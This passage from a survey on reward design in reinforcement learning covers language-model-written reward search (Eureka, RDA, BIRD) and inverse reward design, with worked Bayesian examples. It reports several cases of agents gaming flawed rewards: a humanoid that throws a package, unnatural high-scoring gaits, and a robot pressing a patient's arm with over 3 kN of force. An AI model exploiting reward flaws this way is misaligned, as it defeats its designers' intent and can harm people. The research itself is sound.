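These aids address different errors, so a practitioner could use several on one project, although no study has tested them in combination. Listing objectives comes first because it is meant to catch missing outcomes and double counting, and practitioners cannot later weigh an outcome that nobody measures. It also takes little effort and does not depend on the untested parts of Shi and Knox's procedure.

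It would then make sense for the people concerned to rank a dozen or more behaviours before anyone sets a weight. If the list includes a safe but useless run and a gamble between success and disaster, the score can reveal the two main faults that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards. It can also reveal myopic scoring, because it compares returns rather than single rewards. Because the score doesn't require a trained agent, writers who rely on it have less opportunity to fit the reward to one learner.

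How to set the weights depends on the task. Separate rewards are worth trying when each environment contains only some of the things that matter, as with the vase and the person. When every environment involves the same trade-offs, it may be better to tune a single reward while watching the score, or to let a program fit the weights to the ranking. After either approach, a search for environments where the reward leads to bad behavior can help catch rewards that work only in common or easy situations.

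None of these steps will reliably reveal an exploit that nobody has imagined and the simulator has not produced. If one turns up in training, the writer can add it to the ranked list. Suppose a reward agrees perfectly with a person's ranking of 12 drives, and the writer adds a 13th in which the car waits through green lights. If the person ranks this drive last and the reward gives it the highest value, the two rankings disagree on 12 of 78 pairs, and the score falls from 1 to 0.69.

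## Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have been handing the trial-and-error loop to language models. A program runs the whole loop automatically:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, usually with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions in Python.
2. The program discards code that does not run.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining reward.
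4. The program scores the policies and keeps the best reward.
5. The language model receives that reward with a report on the training, and writes the next batch.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of such a search, in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran. After a million training steps on each, the best policy succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the worst never succeeded. The program kept the best reward function and sent the model a record of how the values of that function's components, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then revised the function.

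Some of that spread could be luck, because each reward was used to train only one policy. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated luck from the choice of reward by training agents on five model-written rewards with five random seeds each. In a grid task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the choice of reward accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in success (plausibly between 66 and 100 per cent). In a simulated hopping task, it accounted for about 7 per cent, though with a very wide margin of error.

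### Eureka and its human baseline

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) made the approach well known. It used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks and reported that these outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. That figure appears to include ties, because the detailed results list 24 tasks (83 per cent) on which Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward.

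The human rewards were written by the researchers who designed the benchmark tasks and were distributed with the benchmarks. The learning settings had been tuned to suit these rewards, but Eureka had a larger advantage. For each task, it ran five searches of five rounds with 16 candidates per round, or 400 rewards in all, and chose among them using the same metric as the final comparison. We do not know how many rewards the benchmarks' designers tried, or whether they kept going once their agents had learned the task. The result is good evidence that a large search can beat published rewards on a known metric, but weak evidence that GPT-4 designs rewards better than an expert who has the same number of attempts.

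The average improvement of 52 per cent is also hard to interpret. For nine of the tasks, Ma and colleagues calculated

score = (E − S) / |H − S|

where E, H and S are the results of training on Eureka's reward, the human reward and the bare task metric. If these results are 14, 12 and 10, Eureka gets a score of 2, twice the human score, although its result is only 17 per cent higher.

On several tasks, Ma and colleagues also gave Eureka the human reward as a starting point, and this worked better than either the human reward or Eureka alone. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at building a reward from them. That would fit the grid-world study, in which participants often ranked the states sensibly but still wrote rewards that favored the wrong behavior when added up.

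Later comparisons with human rewards are mixed. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka ten times on each of five robot tasks with a much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano. The average run did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. Wang and colleagues also used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to add hints to a reward for success. The table shows the success rates for some of their tasks.

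| Task | No hints | Hand-written hints | Model's first attempt | Model's revised hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (8 × 8 grid) | 2% | 100% | 58% | 98% |
| Corridor with a key | 12% | 29% | 31% | 87% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0% | 19% | 16% | 24% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64% | 63% | 38% | 54% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 18% | 20% | 23% |

On the last two tasks, agents did best without hints from anyone.

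The strongest human baseline comes from *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025). Experts in reinforcement learning and game design had spent a long time refining the reward for GT Sophy, a racing agent that beats top human players. The automated search had no racing score to maximise, but it produced agents competitive with GT Sophy.

### With and without the benchmark score

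Eureka is supervised, meaning it uses the benchmark's score to choose between rewards. An unsupervised method has no access to that score and must use a substitute. In the racing study, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, compared the trained cars in pairs, and one of the researchers commented on the best car in each round. Cardenoso and Caarls instead had a language model invent metrics from the task description.

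A supervised search needs an existing metric, and nobody has written a satisfactory one for driving. It also copies any flaw in the metric it is given. An unsupervised search avoids both problems but depends on a judge that may be wrong.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on a task in which a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package, which counted as a success under the task's measure. With RDA, the paper's own unsupervised method, the robot at first leaned on the package with its torso. It delivered the package every time, but a vision-language model used to review the videos detected the weak contact with the hands. The reward-writing model then changed the code so that moving the package earned reward only while both hands touched it.

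Over the whole search, RDA's instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. These scores came from GPT-4.1, not from people. RDA had also chosen its rewards using a GPT model's assessments of the videos, so the evaluation probably favours it.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

Such comparisons are hard to combine because each research group uses its own models, learners and budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) therefore introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs many methods in one program. The paper compares six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained only four.

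REvolve did best in BIRD except on the humanoid tasks, where RDA led. REvolve keeps a population of rewards and combines them. No other method was consistently better than the rest. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *RF-Agent* that a search gets stuck if it keeps only the best reward. Their method stores all past attempts in a tree and gives the model separate instructions for changing a reward's structure and its weights. It did best in their own 17-task comparison but had no consistent advantage in BIRD, which ran it for 5 rounds instead of the published 11.

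The BIRD researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- using the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward during training;
- summarising the feedback;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation.

With 30 tests, about one choice would look clearly helpful by chance.

Gains also shrank in later rounds. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums and revisions mainly adjust the coefficients, but they do not report a count of the edits. They measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, ignoring potential-based hints. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task on the Meta-World benchmark and rose in ten. It also had almost no correlation with the policies' scores.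 Revision can evidently improve a policy without bringing the reward closer to the one a person wrote.

In another test, the researchers split 16 candidate reward functions across different numbers of rounds. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of ten tasks. Writing all 16 at once was worst on the other three, which were two harder manipulation tasks and opening a drawer, so feedback seems to matter mainly when the first batch does not solve the task.

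The researchers also built two new methods that differ only in how they rank candidates. The one that uses the benchmark's signal came first overall, and the unsupervised one, which uses a vision-language model's ratings, came second, so hiding the score from the search reduced performance relatively little. The researchers had looked at benchmark scores on four tasks while developing the unsupervised method, but it still came second when they left those tasks out.

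### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged whether the robot completed the task and whether it moved naturally, without knowing which method had produced each clip. Nine of 67 humanoid policies reached at least 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

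The benchmarks' hand-written rewards are partly at fault. The researchers scripted two humanoid policies without any training, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned about as much as the high-scoring trained policies. The walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, a speed of about 1 metre per second and small control effort, none of which requires an ordinary gait. The supervised methods used this reward to choose between candidate rewards, so a search could have discarded a model-written reward that produced better walking and kept one that made the humanoid move faster by flailing.

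The rating sample is tiny, and both raters belonged to the research team. Both rated naturalness for only 17 clips, with moderate agreement (a correlation of 0.54). Because 70 of the 73 humanoid ratings gave the lowest mark for naturalness, the nine high scorers do not show that a higher reward makes movement less natural. Across all the robots, the raters considered 75 clips successful and 11 of those unnatural. The force on the arm and the scripted policies are firmer evidence because they do not depend on the raters' judgment.

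Replacing the benchmark score with a model that rates videos would not reliably solve the problem, because force is hard to see in a video. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

### Which human errors carry over

Language models can leave out outcomes that matter, as Eureka's thrown package shows, and they can also write harmful hints. In the key-and-door task, one model-written reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. With the task's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always moves forward collects up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, whereas the task's own reward is at most 1. Wang and colleagues note that such rewards are not potential-based, so they lack the guarantee that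 potential-based shaping provides.

The model also made errors about the simulator, such as using the wrong number for an action. Giving it a complete description of the simulator's interface removed these errors in the study's later tests.

Warning the model about common mistakes also helped. In the corridor task, agents succeeded 12 per cent of the time when the model revised its reward using only the training results, 71 per cent when the prompt also listed common mistakes, and 87 per cent when it named the suspected mistake as well. But when the model had the list and a full description of the interface from the start, revision no longer brought a statistically clear gain with any of three models. False warnings can also do harm, as they did in running and hopping tasks with no measure of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero and wrongly reported an exploit in every round,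 so the model removed useful terms from the reward.

Researchers do not yet seem to have tested language models for myopic scoring. The reward for steps forward looks like an example, but the same code could have come from a different mistake. An easy test would be to ask models for the four numbers in Hungry Thirsty and compute the optimal policies, preferably with the task disguised in case the models have read about it.

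Overfitting to one learner is also untested, although automated searches seem especially prone to it. These searches choose from dozens or hundreds of candidates, while participants in the grid-world study tried about four. Eureka's feedback also describes how one particular learner responded to each part of the reward. But Ma and colleagues retrained the final rewards with the same algorithm and settings, and BIRD used only one learner per benchmark. The closest evidence comes from Cardenoso and Caarls, who retrained each final reward with four new random seeds. Some rewards did much better with the seed used in the search than with the new ones, which shows overfitting to a seed but doesn't test for overfitting to an algorithm.

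### When the reward is a model's guess

When a language model writes the reward, the person may contribute only one sentence, such as "Make the humanoid run forward as fast as possible", a task description from Cardenoso and Caarls. If the reward penalizes jerky movement, that penalty comes from the model's prediction of what such requests usually mean. The person may well want smooth movement, but the penalty is not independent evidence of it. A missing penalty doesn't show that the person is indifferent either, because the search may have dropped it to raise the score.

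It is even harder to infer what the person wants from the weights. Most of Eureka's rewards for nine tasks correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards, and a few correlated negatively but produced much better scores. A search selects weights by how well the policies trained on them score, and very different rewards can produce high-scoring policies.

People's reactions to the trained behaviour are better evidence. In one of Eureka's tests, a person wrote comments to correct how a humanoid ran. Most of 20 outside viewers preferred the resulting runner to one trained only for the benchmark's metric, although the preferred runner was a little slower. The Gran Turismo paper points out that users often work out what they want only by watching an agent. Someone who writes one sentence and accepts the final policy misses that opportunity, and the reward function doesn't show what they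 would have objected to.

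## Inferring what the designer wanted from the reward they wrote

A reward written by hand usually contains more of the designer's judgement than one a language model writes from a single sentence. Inverse reward design is meant to separate that judgement from the hints, guesses and adjustments mixed in with it. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. Writing a separate reward for each environment and searching for environments where a reward fails, two of the design aids described earlier, both depend on this method.

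### The standard designer model

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for this and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never considered, and it may drive into it if it treats her reward as complete. But the value her reward gives to lava is no evidence of what she wants, because the robot would have behaved the same on her maps whatever that value was.

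To turn this reasoning into a calculation, a program needs a designer model, which gives the probability that a designer writes a certain reward, given what they want. The standard model, which Ratner and colleagues adapted to combine separate rewards, is

P(D | I, M) = exp(β × V(D, I, M)) / Z(I, M)

- D is the designed reward, I the intended reward and M the training environment.
- V is the expected return, counted by the intended reward, of the behaviour that the designed reward produces in M.
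- β is again the designer's assumed reliability. At β = 0 every reward is equally likely, and as β grows the designer almost always writes one of the best.
- Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The probability that a designer writes a reward D grows exponentially with how well the behaviour D produces serves the designer. The program then applies Bayes' rule. For each possible intended reward, it multiplies the reward's probability before anyone saw D (the prior) by the probability that a designer with that intention would have written D. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the probability of each intention given D (the posterior).

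In one approximation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the program computes how the robot would behave under the designed reward, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. A larger β means more trust in the designer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the rewards in their experiments themselves, at random or by hand, rather than having study participants write them. They chose the rewards on maps without lava, then tested the robot on maps where lava covered 5 per cent of the ground. The robot planned for the worst case among the rewards it inferred the designer might plausibly have intended, and it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. This caution also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is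 simple, and they leave systematic errors and studies with people to future work.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model assumes that designers judge a reward by the behaviour it produces. Survey answers support this, since 18 of 24 practitioners said they watched trained agents. The transcripts of the grid-world study support it less, because 25 of 30 participants justified their numbers by how good each state looked. Both findings could hold if people write a reward by scoring states and then watch the agent to catch bad drafts. This check catches only failures that occur in the layouts people see.

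Booth and colleagues found that at least 11 of their 30 participants submitted a reward that was valid when food and water were close together but not when they were far apart. They count this in favour of inverse reward design, and it is the best evidence for the approach, because a program that knew which layouts a participant had seen would not rely on the reward in the others.

The result also shows that the formula is easy to misapply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define M as the environment in which the designer believes the robot will work. The participants knew that their reward had to work in all 12 layouts, so by that definition M includes the ones with food and water in opposite corners. If a participant's agent starves in those layouts, the program would infer that the participant accepted that outcome. It should use only the layouts in which the participant trained an agent.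 *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the opposite assumption, that the designed reward does not depend on the environment given the intended reward. That would fit a designer who scores states and never looks at an agent.

A second assumption is that designers choose nearly the best reward and that their mistakes are random. Random mistakes would partly cancel out across several rewards, but errors from myopic scoring don't, because it tends to push different people's numbers in the same direction. In Hungry Thirsty, for example, myopic scoring leads people to give credit for not being thirsty.

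The program also has to predict how an agent will behave under each reward, and the usual implementations assume an ideal or nearly ideal planner. Designers watch real learners, and the same reward can work well with one algorithm and hardly at all with another, so a designer may have kept a reward for reasons that no calculation with an ideal planner can reveal. In addition, 29 of the 30 participants added hints, which the model cannot explain as help for a learner because an ideal planner doesn't need them. This does no harm when a hint leaves the best behaviour unchanged, since the model uses only behaviour, but when a hint changes the best behaviour, the program wrongly treats it as something the designer wants.

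The program also needs the right measurements, because it can consider only intended rewards built from the quantities it is given. All ten driving rewards in the audit left out something that matters. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) simulated a case in which the intended reward depended on combinations of features but the program considered only simple weighted sums. The program assigned high probability to an answer that worked badly in new environments. A missing measurement can do more damage than an uncertain weight, because the posterior doesn't show that anything is missing. He and Dragan offer a partial remedy: when a designer notices the omission and adds a feature, the program recalculates the probabilities from all the designer's earlier rewards with that feature included.

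The standard model uses only the reward that the designer submits. Participants in the grid-world study tried about four rewards each, so the model leaves out most of what they wrote.

### Changing the model to match the designer

The simplest fix is to calculate V from the policy that the designer's own learner produces, instead of a planner's policy. *RDA* (Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated reward design, already defines the design problem this way. It uses a learning algorithm where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a general model of the agent. With this change, the program could infer that Singh, Lewis and Barto's reward for being fed and thirsty came from a search for the reward that made one learner eat the most.

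The repair requires a record of the algorithm, its settings and the length of training. It also takes a lot of computation, because calculating Z requires a trained agent for every reward the designer could have written. In the grid-world experiments, training one agent with a deep learning algorithm took 3 to 11 minutes. At that rate, training one agent for each of 500 sampled rewards would take 25 to 92 hours on one machine.

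In a task like Hungry Thirsty, the program can at least reuse every run, because the return under any intended reward depends only on how often the agent is in each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. If the researchers store those four frequencies, they can score the same run under any number of intended rewards.

**A designer who scores states.** A model of myopic scoring would predict the numbers directly, without considering behaviour. One simple version is

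number for a state = a × (its intended reward) + b × (how close it seems to success) + random error

A designer who wants the agent only to eat might still choose a positive b, giving it credit for not being thirsty because it is then closer to eating. The program could assign each designer some probability of being a state scorer and the remaining probability of being a standard designer.

Fitting this model requires rewards from people whose intentions are known and differ from one another. Without that variation, it is impossible to tell which numbers come from the goal and which from the habit. The figure of 25 in 30 is only a rough guide to how many people to treat as state scorers, since at least nine of those 25 wrote a valid reward.

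**Goal and hint apart.** The program can also split the designed reward into two parts:

D = G + H

A written reward can contain goal terms, G, and hint terms, H, which are there to help the agent learn. Only G is evidence of what the designer wants, while H has to make sense as help for the learner. Potential-based hints don't need to be separated from the goal if the agent plans optimally, because they don't change which policies are optimal. For all other hints, the inference program has to be told which terms belong to G and which to H.

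The designer is the easiest source of this information, but published papers often leave it out, as the driving audit found. More rewards of the same kind would not replace it, because a designer who wants only food and adds a hint about water can write the same four numbers every time as one who values water and adds no hint. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes the same difficulty for programs that learn from people's behaviour. If the program allows for any possible bias, even unlimited data cannot identify the goal, because another combination of goal and bias always fits equally well.

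**Drafts as evidence.** A designer who keeps one draft and drops three has made a choice among four rewards. The probability of keeping draft k is

P(keep Dₖ | drafts, I, M) = exp(β × V(Dₖ, I, M)) / Σⱼ exp(β × V(Dⱼ, I, M))

The sum covers only the drafts, so the program needs four trained agents instead of hundreds. Training all four takes between 12 and 44 minutes at the speeds above.

Mindermann and colleagues show what such comparisons can add with the example of Alice, who is writing a reward for a program that books flights. Her first draft counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, gets the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and stops there. Her views on overnight flights can't be inferred from the final reward, because the program never wrongly chose one. In their method, she therefore also chooses between rewards that lead to flights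 she would not have picked, such as a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one. In their simulations, after as few as five questions, choices from small random sets of rewards led to better results in new environments than the standard method did.

Those simulations used a formula in place of each designer. Real drafts are also less informative than well-chosen questions, because nobody chooses them to resolve an uncertainty. To learn from drafts, a project would have to save each one along with the layouts and the behaviour the designer saw. Even then, the designer may be wrong to drop a draft, as designers often were in the grid-world study.

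### An example with P23's reward

P23's reward for Hungry Thirsty, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. Suppose the program starts with only two possible intended rewards and assigns them equal probability. If the designer wants only food, the intended reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. If the designer also values water, it is [0, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives half a point each for not being hungry and not being thirsty.

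The earlier calculation of how often the agent is in each state gives these returns for a run of 200 steps:

| Behaviour | Return if the designer wants only food | Return if the designer values water |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at the water | 0 | 90.9 |
| Commuting, food 3 steps away | 106.3 | 126.1 |
| Commuting, food 9 steps away | 45.2 | 81.0 |

A literal reading takes the 0.5 at face value and concludes that the designer values water.

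The standard model depends on the layout in which the designer tested the reward. Let β be 0.05, and suppose half of all the rewards that the designer could write make the agent stay at the water and half make it commute. With food nine steps away, P23's reward makes the agent stay. The chance of writing a reward that does this is

wants only food: 1 / (1 + exp(0.05 × 45.2)) = 0.094

values water: 1 / (1 + exp(0.05 × (81.0 − 90.9))) = 0.621

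The posterior probability that the designer values water is then

0.621 / (0.621 + 0.094) = 0.87

When the food is three steps away, the reward makes the agent commute, which suits both kinds of designer. The chances are 0.995 and 0.853, and the posterior is 0.46. The program rightly learns almost nothing, because the layout gave the designer no reason to choose the 0.5 carefully.

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 90 per cent of myopic designers who value water would give substantial credit for being hungry but not thirsty, and that 60 per cent of those who want only food would do the same because water leads to food. If a myopic designer gives this credit, the posterior probability that they value water is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60 in either layout, since they do not look at the agent's behaviour. If a designer writes the numbers myopically and then checks the agent,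 both kinds of evidence apply, so the program multiplies their likelihoods.

| Reading of P23's reward | Designed with food 3 steps away | Designed with food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 100% | 100% |
| Standard model | 46% | 87% |
| Myopic designer | 60% | 60% |
| Myopic designer who checks the agent | 56% | 91% |

Each entry is the probability that the designer values water. P23 had been told the metric, so the correct answer is that the designer wanted only food, but all entries except one favour the wrong answer. The program can still choose the right behaviour without inferring P23's wishes correctly. Suppose food is nine steps away and the program maximises the expected return over both possibilities. Commuting gains 45.2 points if the designer wants only food and loses 9.9 if the designer values water, so it is better as long as the probability of valuing water is below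 82 per cent. The myopic model leads to the right behaviour in both columns, but the standard model does so only if the program knows that the designer tested the reward with food close by.

The figures for nine steps assume that the designer watched an agent settle at the water and kept the reward anyway. For a designer who did that, 87 or 91 per cent is reasonable. But P23 may never have seen it happen, in which case the first column applies. P23's spoken remark against rewarding this state is better evidence than any of these calculations, although few projects record such remarks.

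Drafts can make matters worse here if the program counts them as separate evidence. He and Dragan assume that each revised reward is independent of the earlier ones once the intended reward is known. Suppose a myopic designer writes four drafts that all give credit for not being thirsty because of the same mistaken idea. If the program treats the drafts as independent, each one multiplies the odds that the designer values water by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The probability is then 60 per cent after one draft and 84 per cent after four, which is enough to make the agent stay at the water.

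### Can a better model of errors make the answer worse?

One objection to all these repairs is that a detailed model of people's mistakes can mislead more than a simple one if it is wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found something like this in a study of demonstrations. Sixty people recruited online moved through a grid with a goal and tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible rewards. Some people only tried to score points. Others also earned points if a learner watching them did well, which gave them a reason to teach.

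Two programs then guessed the reward from each person's moves. One assumed that the person was only trying to score points, and the other assumed that the person was teaching. The first program guessed more accurately for people who were not teaching, as expected. It was also slightly more accurate for people who were teaching, but not significantly so. Yet the teaching model was an established one that earlier researchers had fitted to such data, and it predicted the teachers' moves better than the first program's model did.

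Part of the reason may be that people differ. Even among those who had a reason to teach, the teaching model was the better description for only 70 per cent. But when Milli and Dragan gave the program a mixture of the two models, its guesses did not improve, even though the mixture predicted people's moves much better than either model alone.

They also prove that better prediction can go with worse inference, using nine observations of people with two possible goals:

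| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

An exact model gives signal 2 a probability of 1/3 for either goal. A wrong model gives it 2/3 for goal B and makes signal 3 correspondingly rarer. The exact model makes the observed signals four times as probable. But only signal 2 leaves the goal in doubt, and there the exact model gives each goal a probability of 1/2, while the wrong model gives goal B 2/3. The probability of identifying all nine goals correctly is (1/2)³ = 0.125 with the exact model and 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148 with the wrong one. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in the second figure, which would reverse the result.)

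The example is less alarming than it looks. Both models assume that the goals are equally common, but goal B is twice as common in the data, and the wrong model won because its own error happened to offset the error in that prior. With the right prior, the exact model scores 0.148 and the wrong one 0.128. Errors can offset each other in practice too, but that is as much a reason to check the prior as to prefer simple models.

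Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a more general reply. They confirm that the danger exists. For tasks with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model and whose reward the program nevertheless gets badly wrong. The construction places the person's peculiarities at exactly the actions that the program observes, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a further condition, they prove that

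expected squared error in the reward's weights ≤ (2 / c) × average error of the human model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the weights. The condition is roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises, it must not become attractive again as the weight rises further. Where this holds, improving the model lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. In grid tasks and a lunar landing game, with simulated and real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

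This answers the objection only in part. Hong and colleagues study demonstrations, and nobody has shown that people who write rewards satisfy the condition. The limit also applies to the error in the weights, and a small error in the weights can change the behaviour completely. With food nine steps away, P23's agent commutes if the second number is 0.37 and stays at the water if it is 0.39.

A lower β is the simple alternative to a detailed error model for written rewards, and the grid-world results allow a rough estimate of its value. On the smaller grid, 3 of 18 participants submitted a reward that failed when food was three steps away. If all of these rewards made the agent stay at the water, the standard model matches that failure rate with β at about 0.015. It then predicts that about a third of rewards will fail at nine steps. In fact 8 of 18 failed, which is close enough for such a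 small sample. With this β, the standard model's estimate for P23's reward at nine steps falls from 87 to 62 per cent, almost the same as the myopic model's, and the agent commutes.

In this example, a realistic estimate of how often designers fail provides most of the benefit of the more detailed model. Mindermann and colleagues likewise warn that β may need tuning to data, and that too high a value can lead to overfitting. With a lower β, however, the program learns less from careful designers. It would also still treat one error repeated in the four drafts as several independent errors.

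### No designer model fitted to real design data

No published work appears to fit a designer model to rewards people wrote, whether by estimating β properly or by comparing the standard model with a myopic one. Booth and colleagues released their code and data and suggested using people's systematic errors to improve inverse reward design, but no one seems to have used the data for this.

Ratner and colleagues came closest to testing the standard designer model. Using it improved the single rewards in their grid study, so it is accurate enough to be useful in at least one setting, but they did not compare it with other designer models. The study by He and Dragan also relied on the standard model without testing whether it described their experts.

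*Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, a student poster by Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor, compares how human-written rewards for Hungry Thirsty rank a set of runs with how the task metric ranks them. Among good runs, it classes only 5 per cent of the rewards as misaligned, compared with 78 per cent among poor runs. That would fit the theory's idea that a written reward is informative about good behaviour but not about other behaviour, though the poster does not state who wrote the rewards.

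The data from the grid-world study would be enough to estimate how often people who want only food give credit for not being thirsty, which is the invented 60 per cent in the example. Bayes' rule also requires the figure for people who value water, 90 per cent in the example, but the data cannot provide it because every participant had the same metric. A new study could give half the participants a metric that counts only hunger and the other half one that also counts thirst, and save every draft with its layout, learner and results. The researchers could then fit each model to some participants and test how often it identifies the metric of the others. This would answer Milli and Dragan's objection directly because it tests the models on inference rather than prediction.

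Such a study could also include people without training. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) asked people who were not AI experts to write either rewards or goals that would produce a given behaviour, and found them about equally good at both. The data might help to fit a designer model, because the researchers know which behaviour each person was trying to produce. But the researchers specified only a behaviour, not an intended reward, and many different intentions can lead to the same behaviour.
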